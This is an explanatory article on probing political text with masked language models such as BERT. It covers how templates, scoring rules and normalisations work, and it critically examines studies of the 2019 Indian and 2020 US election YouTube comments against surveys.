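# Probing Political Text for Partisan Associations with Masked Language Models

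## What is a masked language model, and what can it be asked about political text?

A masked language model predicts a hidden word in a sentence from the words on both sides of it. Around 2020, researchers began to train these models on political text, such as comments under news videos, and to use the predicted words as evidence of how the people who wrote the text talk about politics. The sentence with the hidden word is called a template. A probe is the whole measurement, made up of the model, templates, candidate words and scoring rule.

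In *Fringe News Networks*, KhudaBukhsh, Sarkar and colleagues (2021) used the template "The biggest problem of America is [blank]". They made six versions of a model named BERT by training each one further on comments that viewers had left on one US cable news network's YouTube channel in the nine weeks after the 2020 presidential election. For MSNBC, a liberal network, the three most probable words were "trump", "covid" and "unemployment". For One America News, a small conservative network, they were "communism", "corruption" and "socialism". "Corruption" appeared in five of the six lists, but the output doesn't show whose corruption the commenters had in mind.

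The lists resemble poll results, but they come from calculating which words tend to fit in which places, not from asking viewers questions.

### How the model fills a blank

Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google introduced the model in *BERT* (2018). It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000. A common word is usually one token, while a rarer one is split into several. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) gives the example of "scrolling", which becomes "scroll" and "##ing". Each blank holds only one token, so a politician whose surname splits into pieces cannot appear as the answer. Palakodety, KhudaBukhsh and Carbonell ran into this problem with YouTube comments on India's 2019 general election in *Mining Insights from Large-Scale Corpora Using Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2020). Three quarters of the terms that occurred at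 least five times in the comments were missing from BERT's vocabulary, so the researchers first added the 900 most frequent tokens from the comments.

A model first goes through pretraining, which is general training on a large body of text. For BERT, this was 800 million words from books and 2.5 billion words from English Wikipedia. Devlin and colleagues selected 15 per cent of the tokens in each passage at random and had the model predict them. They replaced 80 per cent of the selected tokens with a special mask token, replaced 10 per cent with random tokens and left 10 per cent unchanged. They did not mask every selected token because the mask token does not occur in the ordinary sentences the model would later process. After each round of predictions, the training procedure adjusted the model's parameters, 110 million of them in the smaller version, to make the correct tokens more probable.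 The original text supplied the answers, so no human had to label anything.

At a blank, the trained model computes a score s(w) for every token w in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

P(w) = exp(s(w)) / Σ exp(s(v)), where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary.

The probabilities of all 30,000 or so tokens add up to one, so even the most probable token can have a low probability. When Palakodety and colleagues gave the original BERT the template "Narendra [blank]", the most probable word was "Kumar", at 16 per cent. The published lists for the American networks give only the order of the words, so a reader cannot tell whether "communism" led by a wide or narrow margin.

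A masked language model predicts a missing word from the words on both sides of it. In "Trump has [blank] the 2020 election", BERT uses "the 2020 election" as well as "Trump has". A GPT-type model, which works from left to right, would use only "Trump has".

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, called the base model, on a chosen body of text. Palakodety and colleagues showed its effect with the template "[blank] Gandhi". The base model gave "Indira", the long-dead prime minister, a probability of 82 per cent. After fine-tuning on comments from national news channels, the top prediction was "Rahul", one of the two leading candidates in 2019, at 58 per cent. The second was "Fake", at 8 per cent, which looks like a taunt picked up from the comments, so the predictions reflected both who was in the news and what some people thought of him.

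Fine-tuning also commonly means training a model on labelled examples to classify text. In *Journalist Ideology and the Production of News*, Boxell, Conway and Longuet-Marx (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a successor to BERT pretrained on more text, on articles that politicians had shared on Twitter. Their version predicts the party of the politician who shared each article and does not fill in blanks. In the fill-in-the-blank studies, fine-tuning means training the model further on word prediction, using new text.

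### Where the blanks came from

Psychologists and teachers used blanks long before computer scientists did. In 1897, Hermann Ebbinghaus tested intellectual ability with passages from which he had removed words or syllables. Wilson Taylor coined the name "cloze" in 1953 for a readability test that deletes words from a text, such as every fifth one, and counts how many of the gaps people fill correctly. *Seventy Years of Cloze Testing* (Špetla and Foltýnek, 2026) traces the method from there into language teaching, brain research and, lately, the training of language models. Psycholinguists use it to measure cloze probability, the share of people who complete a given sentence with a given word. BERT's output resembles a cloze probability but doesn't give each person equal weight. Each person in a cloze test answers once, while the text BERT learned from may include a thousand comments by one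 person and none by another.

After seventy years of using cloze tests, researchers still have not settled what filling in a blank measures in people. Older studies found that changing which words were deleted, or how the answers were scored, could produce a radically different test. Špetla and Foltýnek quote the language-testing researcher Charles Alderson, who concluded in 1979 that each cloze test "needs to be validated in its own right".

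A second line of work began with word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, with words that occur in similar contexts close together. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists infer a person's associations from reaction times. Their version compares how close two sets of words, such as male and female names, are to two sets of attribute words, such as terms for career and family. With it, they reproduced a range of known human biases from ordinary Web text. These older embeddings give a word the same numbers in every sentence, so "stick" is represented identically in "a stick" and "let's stick to". BERT's representation of a word changes with its context, so the test does not carry over directly. Researchers therefore put the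 words into templates. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues, 2022) surveys this work.

The third source, *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019), tried to get facts out of language models. It turned database entries into sentences such as "Dante was born in [blank]" and checked how high the model ranked the right word among some 21,000 candidates. Without fine-tuning, the larger BERT ranked the right answer in its top ten for 57.1 per cent of general-knowledge questions. A purpose-built system trained on labelled examples reached 63.5 per cent.

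Petroni and colleagues knew that rewording a question could improve or worsen the results. They argued that a single template gives a lower bound on the facts a model holds. If one phrasing produces "Florence", the model holds that fact, even if another phrasing fails to produce it. This argument requires a true answer, and later fact probes also rely on one. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) describes one such probe, BEAR, which offers the model a true answer among plausible false ones and compares the likelihoods of the complete statements. No database lists the biggest problem of America, so when two political templates disagree, neither result is a lower bound, and the researcher needs some other reason to prefer one.

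### The text, its writers and the model

The same predicted word can be evidence about three things. Most directly, it is evidence about the wording of a body of text. If "communism" becomes the top prediction after fine-tuning on One America News comments, something in those comments probably made the word more likely in that position. This inference can still be wrong, because the prediction also reflects the base model's training on books and Wikipedia.

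Inferring the opinions of the people who wrote the text requires a further assumption. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) notes that the embedding test assumes that closeness between words in people's language reflects associations in their minds. But commenters quote opponents, joke and repeat slogans, so their words may not reflect their own views. Commenters are also only part of the public. Palakodety and colleagues, who hoped to complement costly surveys, collected 6.2 million comments but could use only the 1.9 million in English, in a country where most voters argue about politics in other languages. A probe may therefore describe those comments well without giving an accurate picture of the electorate.

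Other researchers study the associations that the model itself learned in pretraining. Delobelle and colleagues give the example "[blank] is a doctor", which the original BERT completes with "He" at 62 per cent and "She" at 32 per cent. These associations contaminate the results for someone who wants to know what MSNBC's commenters wrote. If a study doesn't state whether its target is the model or the text, readers can't tell which part of a number is signal.

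### Why an association need not be a bias

Suppose a newspaper covers a month-long trial daily and then prints this invented sentence: "A jury on Tuesday convicted Paul Arden, the corrupt former state treasurer, of taking bribes." A model fine-tuned on that paper will probably link "Arden", the entity in the template, with "corrupt", the attribute word, more strongly than the base model did. The association is real, and accurate reporting of a conviction would produce it. Caliskan and colleagues allowed for such cases, writing that the associations in text may be morally neutral, problematic or "simply veridical", meaning that they match the facts.

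An association also doesn't reveal a stance, a position for or against something. A columnist who writes "Arden is not corrupt" still uses "Arden" and "corrupt" together. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) tested how models handle negation by inserting it by hand into fact templates, and found that BERT gave "fly" a high probability after both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot". Because of this problem, Palakodety and colleagues deleted every comment that contained a word such as "not" or "can't", about a fifth of their collection, and retrained. The order of their results did not change, which is reassuring for that data set, but deleting these comments does not address sarcasm or quotation.

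Robert Entman defined framing in 1993 as selecting certain aspects of a subject and making them prominent in order to promote a particular view of the problem, its causes or its remedy. Willamette University's *Selection and Salience (Entman)* reproduces his definition. One newspaper may present the Arden story as one man's greed, and another as the result of weak campaign finance rules. Both can take the same stance, condemning Arden equally, even though they frame the story differently.

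Slant is a systematic difference in how sources cover or word the same political matters. Only comparing coverage reveals it, and every sentence in a slanted paper may be true. If the paper ran forty articles on Arden and one on an equally serious conviction in the other party, the slant lies in the selection. *You're Not Gonna Believe This* (2025) calls this "partisan coverage filtering", in which outlets report the facts that favour their side. A researcher can also define slant by how readers perceive an article. Boxell and colleagues asked how liberal or conservative a reader would take an article to be, then checked their model's output against independent ratings from human coders who had not seen the outlet's name.

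Calling a slant a bias adds a judgement, which needs a standard. The usual standard is neutrality. *From Entity Mentions to Tone* (2026) treats media bias as a departure from neutrality in the choice of stories, the tone or the space given to each side. But scholars disagree on what the term means, and *Unraveling Media Perspectives* (2025) notes that some definitions are partly opposite to one another. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) divides even "political bias" alone into openly favourable or hostile language, selective coverage of issues, and the presentation of the same facts as success or failure. A newspaper could be fair by one of these measures and unfair by another. In the Arden case, someone would have to establish how many articles a neutral newspaper would have run, and a probability for the word "corrupt" contains no information about that.

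### What a mistaken reading can do

People already argue about media bias, and a probe's score can become part of that argument. In a 2019 Gallup survey that Boxell and colleagues cite, 42 per cent of US adults thought the national news media too liberal and 13 per cent too conservative. The share with a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the mass media fell from 51 per cent in 2000 to 28 per cent in 2025, and among Republicans from 47 to 8. Anyone who wants to accuse an outlet of bias will easily find an audience for a score that seems to prove it, and the outlet will have trouble rebutting a score from a model with 110 million parameters.

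Claims that a model is biased can go beyond the evidence in the same way. The 62 per cent for "He" is evidence about one template. It does not establish that a system built on BERT would treat women who are doctors worse. Delobelle and colleagues found no tangible evidence that internal bias scores of this kind correlate with biased behaviour in practical tasks.

Misread probe results may do the most harm to the people named in the template. Palakodety and colleagues also tried "Hindus are [blank]" and "Muslims are [blank]". In one check, they trained a separate model for each religion, leaving out comments that mentioned the other. The most probable word for both groups was "fools", at between 7 and 10 per cent, followed by "terrorists", at about 6 per cent. They read the near-identical lists as a hint of polarisation between two communities that were insulting each other. Quoting only one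 list as what Indians think would present a slur as a measurement.

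## How is a blank turned into a score?

Ranked lists of predicted words are hard to compare across dozens of politicians or outlets, so most studies reduce the probabilities behind each list to a single number, the association score. There are several rules for calculating it, and they can give conflicting results for the same model. The invented probabilities below illustrate this. A model might give them to two attribute words in the template "[name] is [blank]", first for politicians A and B, and then with the name hidden as well.

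| Name in the template | P(honest) | P(corrupt) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| B | 0.006 | 0.002 |
| Hidden | 0.012 | 0.004 |

### Probabilities and log ratios

The simplest score is the raw probability of a word in the blank. By that score, A is linked more than three times as strongly as B to "honest" and five times as strongly to "corrupt". A can score higher on both because words about character get a larger share of the probability after A's name than after B's. Comparing raw probabilities assumes that this share is the same for every name.

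A log ratio drops that assumption by comparing two words after the same name:

log ratio(name) = ln [ P(honest | name) / P(corrupt | name) ]

For A this is ln 2, or 0.69, and for B it is ln 3, or 1.10. A positive number means "honest" is the more probable word. The logarithm makes the scale symmetrical, so "twice as probable" gives 0.69 and "half as probable" gives -0.69.

Both politicians score as more honest than corrupt. But a score of zero is neutral only if the two words are equally probable when the sentence contains no name. Here, "honest" is already three times as probable as "corrupt" without a name, perhaps because people write it more often in that position.

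### Correcting for a head start

Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, proposed a correction for this kind of head start. They were studying gender in BERT, and their score predicts the person from the attribute. To score "programmer", they gave BERT the template "[blank] is a programmer" and took the probability of "he". Then they hid the attribute too and took the probability of "he" in "[blank] is a [blank]", which reflects how readily BERT predicts "he" from the sentence structure alone. They divided the one by the other, took the logarithm, did the same for "she", and subtracted:

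bias(programmer) = ln [ P(he | programmer) / P(he | hidden) ] - ln [ P(she | programmer) / P(she | hidden) ]

They called the result the log probability bias score. *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024), which covers European languages, still includes it.

For political text it is often more natural to turn the score round and predict the attribute from the name. The reference is then the probability of the attribute word with the name hidden:

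score(name) = ln [ P(honest | name) / P(honest | hidden) ] - ln [ P(corrupt | name) / P(corrupt | hidden) ]

A's name raises the probability of "honest" from 0.012 to 0.020, which contributes 0.51, and the probability of "corrupt" from 0.004 to 0.010, which contributes 0.92. A's score is therefore 0.51 - 0.92 = -0.41. B's name halves the probability of both words, so B scores 0. Both politicians leaned towards "honest" on the raw log ratio, but on this score A leans towards "corrupt" and B leans neither way.

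Turning the score round would be harmless if the model's probabilities all came from one joint distribution, a single consistent assignment of probabilities to whole sentences. In that case the two directions must agree:

ln [ P(x | y) / P(x) ] = ln [ P(y | x) / P(y) ]

Both sides equal the pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance. With a masked language model, the two sides are not guaranteed to be equal. *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models* (2023) explains that a joint distribution over sequences of L tokens from a vocabulary of size V has V^L - 1 free parameters. A masked model supplies far more conditional probabilities than that, so they may not all be consistent with a single joint distribution.

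In *CONTESTS*, Wagner, Slavutsky and Abend (2024) computed the probability of two adjacent words twice, once predicting the left word first and once predicting the right word first. They used Wikipedia text and news articles newer than the models. The two results differed systematically for all seven masked models on both data sets. The median difference was close to zero, but individual differences varied widely. An average over many names and words may therefore change less with prediction order than a score for one politician and one adjective.

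The correction also removes a bias that a researcher might want to measure. Delobelle and colleagues describe an earlier study of a Dutch model that counted the higher baseline probability of male pronouns as the bias itself. Dividing by the reference would have removed that finding. Whether to apply the correction depends on whether the researcher is studying the model's general tendencies or the effect of one particular word.

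A corrected score of zero means that the name or attribute leaves the balance where the reference template had it, which is not necessarily neutral. Kurita and colleagues found that 80.0 per cent of positive traits and 78.9 per cent of negative traits had a stronger association with "he" than with "she". Such similar shares suggest a general tilt towards "he" that the correction did not remove. One possible reason is that the hidden attribute in the reference for these traits, "[blank] is [blank]", could be almost anything, while the list held only traits. Kurita and colleagues counted the share of scores above zero, and *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* (Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh, 2022) did the same. This makes the problem worse, because a score of 0.01 counts as much as a score of 2.

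### Dividing by another model

A researcher comparing news outlets usually has one fine-tuned model per outlet. The template can then stay the same while the reference comes from a different model. Guo, Ma and Vosoughi (2023), in *Capturing Topic Framing via Masked Language Modeling*, tried two versions of this normalisation on ten US outlets:

general normalisation = P(word | outlet's model) / P(word | base model)

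domain normalisation = P(word | outlet's model) / P(word | model fine-tuned on all outlets)

Dividing by either the base model or the model trained on all outlets roughly doubled the agreement between the outlet rankings and human judgements, but the two methods measure different things. Dividing by the base model measures what fine-tuning changed, including the shift from the prose of books and Wikipedia to that of news, and discounts everything the base model already predicted. Dividing by the model trained on all outlets removes the general style of news and any slant that all ten outlets share, leaving what is distinctive about one outlet. An outlet that supplies more of the text also has more influence on this model, which makes the outlet look more ordinary.

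### Where the reference cancels

The correction changes the scores of A and B but not the gap between them. It subtracts the same term, ln(0.012 / 0.004) = 1.10, from each raw log ratio, so the term cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. A minus B is 0.69 - 1.10 = -0.41 before the correction and -0.41 - 0 = -0.41 after it. The correction can therefore move a politician's score across zero, but it can't change which of two politicians is closer to "honest". The same holds for two outlets whose probabilities are divided by those of the same base model.

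Kurita and colleagues' main tests compared lists of attributes, such as career words and family words, by subtracting the average score for one list from the average for the other. If both lists go through the same templates, the pronouns' reference probabilities also cancel in that subtraction, so the correction does not change the result. It does affect their finding that 88.5 per cent of job titles, taken from the best-paid records in a Maryland county's salary data, leaned towards "he".

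Guo and colleagues did not subtract logarithms. They represented each outlet by a vector, a list of the probabilities of the same words in the same order, and compared vectors u and v by cosine distance:

distance(u, v) = 1 - Σ u(w)v(w) / ( √Σ u(w)² × √Σ v(w)² ), where each sum runs over the words w.

The distance is zero when two vectors point in the same direction, whatever their lengths. The reference does not cancel out of this distance. In an example that shows this, A and B are two outlets' models filling the same blank, the "hidden" row is the base model, and an invented outlet C has 0.008 for "honest" and 0.006 for "corrupt".

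| Compared with A | Log-ratio gap, raw | Log-ratio gap, divided | Cosine distance, raw | Cosine distance, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.010 | 0.019 |
| C | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.016 | 0.014 |

Dividing by the base model's values multiplies every "honest" entry by about 83 and every "corrupt" entry by 250, which triples the weight of "corrupt" relative to "honest". This changes A's nearest neighbour by cosine distance from B to C, but A remains equally far from both by log ratio (shown here without its sign).

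With longer word lists, the reweighting can become extreme. If the base model gives a word a probability of 0.00001, normalisation multiplies that word's entry by 100,000, and a small chance pattern in the training text can outweigh everything else. But without normalisation, a few very common words dominate the distance and make all outlets look alike. Whether normalisation helps therefore needs to be tested on each data set.

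### Lists of words and the fixed total

People have many ways to call a politician dishonest, and a score built on "corrupt" catches only one of them. A common remedy is to add up probabilities over lists of words:

score = Σ P(word), over the positive list - Σ P(word), over the negative list

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) used this rule to score models on a political questionnaire, with lists of words for agreeing and disagreeing. If one list led by more than 0.3, a threshold they set by trial, they recorded strong agreement or strong disagreement.

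Adding up the probabilities in each list assumes that the lists are equally complete. Suppose the model gives "crooked" 0.006 and "dishonest" 0.004 after A's name. A negative list of "corrupt", "crooked" and "dishonest" then sums to 0.020, the same as the probability of "honest", and A's log ratio falls from 0.69 to 0 even though the model hasn't changed. Including "decent" and "trustworthy" in the other list would raise it again. A sum also depends mostly on its most common word, so two words in a list of twenty may determine nearly all of it.

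Synonyms can distort a score because the probabilities at a blank must add up to one, so a higher probability for one word lowers the rest. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, studied this effect in GPT-2 and GPT-3, which predict text from left to right. When prompted for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". When the researchers replaced "USA" with "U.S. of A.", "Canada" came out ahead, because most of the probability for the right country had gone to its more common names. Similarly, a score that uses only "corrupt" will understate how critical an outlet is if the outlet prefers "crooked".

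A new topic can have the same effect on a larger scale. Suppose B retires, and half the probability at the blank moves to "retired" while the probabilities of all other words fall in proportion. "Honest" falls from 0.012 to 0.006 and "corrupt" from 0.004 to 0.002, which are B's numbers in the first table. Each word's corrected score is then -0.69, and a researcher looking only at "honest" might report that B had lost a reputation for honesty. The log ratio of the two words stays the same here because both probabilities halved, but it does change when "crooked" takes probability mainly from "corrupt".

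Holtzman and colleagues used a remedy similar to the correction for a head start, dividing each answer's probability by its probability after a short, neutral piece of the prompt, such as "because". For the largest GPT-3, this raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, from 33.2 to 58.0 per cent. It lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the right continuation of a passage, from 57.6 to 53.5 per cent. They could tell where the remedy helped and where it hurt because both tests have an answer key, but there is no answer key for a blank about a politician.

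### Words that never reach the score

Many probes consider only words the researcher chose beforehand. In some of their templates, Guo and colleagues limited the choice to a pair of antonyms such as "good" and "bad", because the free predictions sometimes had nothing to do with the topic. This keeps the output readable, but it can hide how little of the probability the score is based on. In the worked example, "honest" and "corrupt" together receive 0.8 per cent of the probability after B's name, so a score based on them ignores the other 99.2 per cent. If the most likely word is "retired", the model's predictions have little to do with B's honesty. Cosine distance hides the problem completely, since it treats probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 exactly like probabilities of 0.00002 and 0.00001. Publishing the total probability of the candidate words would let readers see when this happens.

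Other probes let the model supply the words and keep only the most likely ones. Delobelle and colleagues describe a test, DisCo, that keeps the three most likely words for each name, and a variant that keeps words with a probability above 0.1. That variant would discard every number in the worked example. Feng and colleagues kept the top ten words. Guo and colleagues pooled the top words of all outlets for their automatically generated templates, and gave a word a probability of zero for any outlet where it was not among the top words.

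Replacing a small probability with zero can exaggerate the difference between outlets. If "corrupt" is the tenth most likely word for one outlet at 0.0100 and the eleventh for another at 0.0099, a top-ten cut-off keeps the first value and sets the second to zero. Dividing by a reference cannot restore the lost value, and a log ratio cannot use the word because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Rerunning the analysis with a different cut-off is an easy way to check whether a result depends on the one chosen.

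### Scoring a whole sentence

Instead of scoring one blank, a researcher can write out "A is honest" and "A is corrupt" in full and score each sentence. Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, studied the usual method, the pseudo-log-likelihood (PLL). It hides each token of the sentence in turn, takes the log probability of the correct token given all the others, and adds up the results:

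PLL(sentence) = Σ ln P(token t | all the other tokens), where the sum runs over every token t in the sentence.

The sentence with the higher (less negative) total counts as the better fit. The total includes both the probability of "A" given "honest" and the probability of "honest" given "A", so a difference between two sentences mixes both directions of prediction. In tests of factual knowledge, *BEAR* (2024) reports that performance drops significantly when the score counts only the answer's tokens instead of the whole sentence.

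The score is called a pseudo-log-likelihood because a masked language model defines no explicit probability for a sentence. In a left-to-right model, the log probabilities of successive tokens add up to the log probability of the sentence, whereas a masked model's total measures how well the words predict one another. Salazar and colleagues illustrate the difference with "San Francisco". GPT-2 scores it at -8.69, of which -7.75 comes from predicting "San" with nothing before it. RoBERTa scores it at -1.01, because "San" is almost certain once "Francisco" is visible. A political nickname such as "Crooked Hillary" would probably gain in the same way. Each word makes the other easier to predict, so the phrase could score well even in text that seldom uses it.

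Totals from models with different vocabularies are not directly comparable. BERT and RoBERTa split words differently, so the sum for the same sentence can have more terms in one model than in the other.

### Words split into several tokens

A blank holds one token, but many names and insults are split into several. Pseudo-log-likelihood can score a sentence of any length, but Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, found that it inflates the scores of split words. For example, BERT's vocabulary splits "souvenir" into "so", "##uven" and "##ir". The method hides one piece at a time, and the two visible pieces make the hidden one easy to predict, so the whole word gets a high score even where it is a surprising choice. Kauf and Ivanova found the same inflation for "hooligan", a word that a study of protest coverage might well include.

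Their correction hides the piece under test and every later piece of the same word. For "souvenir", the model then has to predict "so" from the rest of the sentence, "##uven" from the sentence plus "so", and "##ir" from the sentence plus both. Hiding all the pieces each time penalised "hooligan" too heavily. On 67,000 pairs of acceptable and unacceptable English sentences, the left-to-right correction raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 85.4 to 86.7 per cent. The gain is small because those pairs are closely matched. The problem can be larger in a political probe that compares words as different as "honest" and "hooligan", and its size also depends on the model. BERT's vocabulary splits 8 per cent of the words in the Brown corpus, a standard collection of English texts, and RoBERTa's splits 25 per cent.

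Averaging over a word's pieces instead of summing them inflates the scores of long words again, though it may seem a fairer way to treat them. The last piece of "souvenir" is nearly certain once the others are visible, which raises the average, so "souvenir" can score higher than the one-token word "gift". *BEAR* recommends the sum.

Using two blanks at once has a different flaw. Torroba Hennigen and Kim (2023), in *Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models*, point out that a masked model predicts each hidden token as if it were independent of the others. Suppose the correct way to fill "[blank] [blank] won" is "Joe Biden" half the time and "Donald Trump" the other half. Multiplying the separate predictions gives "Joe Trump" a probability of one quarter. On pairs of adjacent words from one data set, BERT's independent predictions had a perplexity of 75, equivalent to choosing among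 75 equally likely tokens. A joint distribution fitted to BERT's one-blank predictions lowered the perplexity to 22.

Many studies avoid these problems by dropping words that are not in the model's vocabulary, which changes what they measure. When Kurita and colleagues ran the older embedding test with only the words in BERT's vocabulary, just five of its African American names remained, and a known racial association was no longer statistically significant. Their own score uses a few common words, such as "he" and "she", instead of long lists of names.

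Husse and Spitz (2022), in *Mind Your Bias*, repeated those tests with different word lists. Kurita and colleagues had reported an effect size of 0.87 for the link between flowers and pleasant words and between insects and unpleasant ones. Husse and Spitz got 0.41 with the simplified lists, 0.17 with every word in BERT's vocabulary and 0.09 with the full lists. In a test on mental and physical illness, the effect size went from -0.26 with the simplified lists to 0.26 with the full ones. Some rare words had probabilities so low that the calculation returned no valid number.

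## Can a probe recover what an online audience thinks?

Two studies used scores of this kind in place of opinion polls. Palakodety and colleagues studied India's 2019 general election, and KhudaBukhsh and colleagues, a team with one member in common, studied the weeks after the 2020 US presidential election. The Indian study could compare its findings with surveys and election results, while the American study compared its findings with those of another method applied to the same comments.

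### Votes for Modi and Gandhi

The Indian comments came from 38 YouTube news channels, 14 national and 24 regional, over the 100 days before the election results. The researchers checked 100 of the 130,067 videos by hand and found that 72 were about politics. They fine-tuned a separate copy of BERT on each week's English comments, then gave each copy the templates "Vote for [blank]" and "[blank] will win".

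Every week, the two most probable parties were Prime Minister Narendra Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) and Rahul Gandhi's opposition Congress party. The BJP, which went on to win the election, had the higher probability, and "Modi" was much more probable than "Rahul", as Gandhi is popularly known.

Simply counting the words after "vote for" might have found the same winner, since the phrase occurred 26,301 times in the comments. Palakodety and colleagues argued that a model is more useful for rare wordings. "Cast your vote to" occurred only 22 times, too few for a reliable count, but a model can still compute probabilities for the next word from what it learned from similar phrases.

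To test whether BERT's predictions merely reflected phrase counts, they deleted every comment containing "vote for Modi", kept those containing "vote for Rahul", and retrained the model. They did the same with "Modi will win".

| Template | Comments used | P(Modi) | P(Rahul) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote for [blank] | All | 0.2345 | 0.0065 | 36 |
| Vote for [blank] | Without "vote for Modi" | 0.1025 | 0.0042 | 24 |
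| [blank] will win | All | 0.2549 | 0.0219 | 12 |
| [blank] will win | Without "Modi will win" | 0.1721 | 0.0122 | 14 |

A model that only counted exact phrases would have put Rahul ahead after the deletion. BERT still put Modi ahead, so it must have drawn on other comments. Palakodety and colleagues concluded that BERT "could still infer stronger support for Modi" from them.

Those other comments could produce Modi's lead without expressing support. Modi was prime minister, and if his name appeared in far more comments than Rahul Gandhi's, it would tend to get a higher probability in almost any template. Dividing by a reference probability, as Kurita and colleagues did for pronouns, would have helped to separate popularity from prominence, but the study reports raw probabilities. The choice of names may also have lowered Gandhi's score. The score counts only "Rahul", but a comment that reads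 "Rahul Gandhi will win" makes "Gandhi" more probable before "will win".

Modi and Gandhi were much closer in surveys than in the probabilities. In the last week of March 2019, Lokniti-CSDS (2019), an Indian election research programme, asked 10,010 people in 19 states whom they wanted as prime minister, without offering any names. Modi got 43 per cent and Gandhi 24 per cent, a ratio of less than two to one. When interviewers offered only those two names, Modi got 45 per cent and Gandhi 32, so the wording of a survey matters too, but its effect here was small compared with the ratio of 36 between the probabilities. The BJP took about 37 per cent of the vote and Congress about 19.

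Palakodety and colleagues cited a survey in which 88 per cent of Indians viewed Modi favourably, and they described support for Gandhi as very low. But *Three Years In, Modi Remains Very Popular* (Stokes, Manevich and Chwe, 2017), the report on that survey, put Gandhi's favourable rating at 58 per cent. Many respondents evidently liked both men. A template with one blank cannot show this, because the two names compete to fill it.

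The probe got the order right, but this is weak evidence that it measures opinion. There were two main contenders, and most polls also predicted a BJP victory. Any method that favoured the more prominent name would have given the same result.

### The week of the war talk

In the third week, the probabilities of both parties in "[blank] will win" fell sharply. Earlier in February, terrorists had attacked Pulwama, in Indian-administered Kashmir. A Pakistan-based group claimed responsibility, and India responded with air strikes. Palakodety and colleagues found that many commenters were now discussing who would win a war. This shifted probability from the parties to "India" and "Pakistan", which could happen even if no voters switched parties.

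Unlike a pollster's question about who will win the election, the template left the topic open. The researchers recognised the change in topic only because they looked at the other predicted words. A chart showing only the two parties would have suggested that support had collapsed. "Will win" is also a forecast, so a Congress supporter who expected the party to lose could write "Modi will win" as readily as a BJP supporter.

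### The biggest problem of India

The researchers also trained models on each month's comments and gave them "The biggest problem of India is [blank]". The top three answers were:

| Month in 2019 | National channels | All channels |
|---|---|---|
| February | terrorism 24%, Pakistan 17%, corruption 14% | terrorism 28%, corruption 16%, Kashmir 6% |
| March | unemployment 14%, terrorism 9%, corruption 9% | corruption 47%, terrorism 12%, poverty 10% |
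| April | unemployment 29%, poverty 14%, corruption 7% | corruption 36%, unemployment 21%, terrorism 7% |
| May | unemployment 21%, corruption 19%, terrorism 7% | corruption 25%, unemployment 21%, poverty 8% |

Palakodety and colleagues compared the probe's answers with a mid-2018 survey of 2,521 people. According to Pew Research Center's *A Sampling of Public Opinion in India* (2019), 76 per cent of Indian adults called the lack of jobs a very big problem, 73 per cent rising prices, 66 per cent corrupt officials and 65 per cent terrorism. Three of these four problems appear in the probe's lists, and the researchers took the overlap as a sign that fine-tuning BERT could be "an interesting alternative to traditional surveys".

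Rising prices, the second-largest worry in the survey, do not appear in any of the published lists. The phrase is too long for one blank, although a word such as "inflation" could have fit. Palakodety and colleagues attributed the discrepancies to the Pulwama attack, which happened after the survey, but that would only explain why "Pakistan" and "Kashmir" appear, not why rising prices are missing. The survey's percentages also can't be compared with the model's, because Pew's respondents rated each problem separately and could call all of them very big, while the probabilities of the words that could fill a blank must add up to 100%.

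Surveys from the election season match the probe less well. In one from just before the vote, reported in Business Standard's *Unemployment, religious nationalism top poll issues*, 20 per cent named unemployment as the biggest issue facing India, 15 per cent development, and 13 per cent law, governance and corruption. Lokniti also asked voters which issue mattered most to their vote, and The Hindu reported that the share naming unemployment fell from 21 per cent in late March to 12 per cent in interviews after voting. In the probe, "unemployment" rose between March and April and was still higher in May than in March.

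Only 2 per cent of voters in either Lokniti survey named national security, the Pulwama attack or the air strikes when asked about their vote, while "terrorism" led the probe's February lists. Part of the gap may come from the question, since people may not vote on what they consider the country's biggest problem. Lokniti's analysts also suspected that security influenced more voters than would name it. Voters who had heard of the air strikes were much keener than others to give Modi's government another term. A probe of comments might pick up a concern that people don't mention when an interviewer asks about their vote, but the study's method can't distinguish this from a surge of comments under war videos.

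In the table, the March probability of "corruption" is 9 per cent for the national channels but 47 per cent for all channels, a larger jump than the regional channels' share of comments would suggest. They supplied only 22 per cent of the English comments over the whole period. If their share in March was similar, and every regional comment had completed the sentence with "corruption", a weighted average would still have reached only 29 per cent. A model does not average comments in this way, and chance differences between two training runs may explain part of the jump. Whatever the cause, if adding a modest number of comments can move the figure by 38 points, a monthly change of ten or twenty points is hard to interpret as a change in opinion.

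The most promising result came from another model, which Palakodety and colleagues trained on comments from channels in Tamil Nadu. They asked for the biggest problem of Chennai, the state capital. The models trained on comments from national channels and from all channels returned corruption, terrorism and unemployment, the same problems they returned for India. The Tamil Nadu model returned the city's water crisis, which drew worldwide attention in June, after the last comments in the data. A national survey would probably have had too few respondents in Chennai to detect the crisis. But this is one success, and the researchers do not report how many other cities they tried or whether the model also produced false alarms.

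### Insults for two religions

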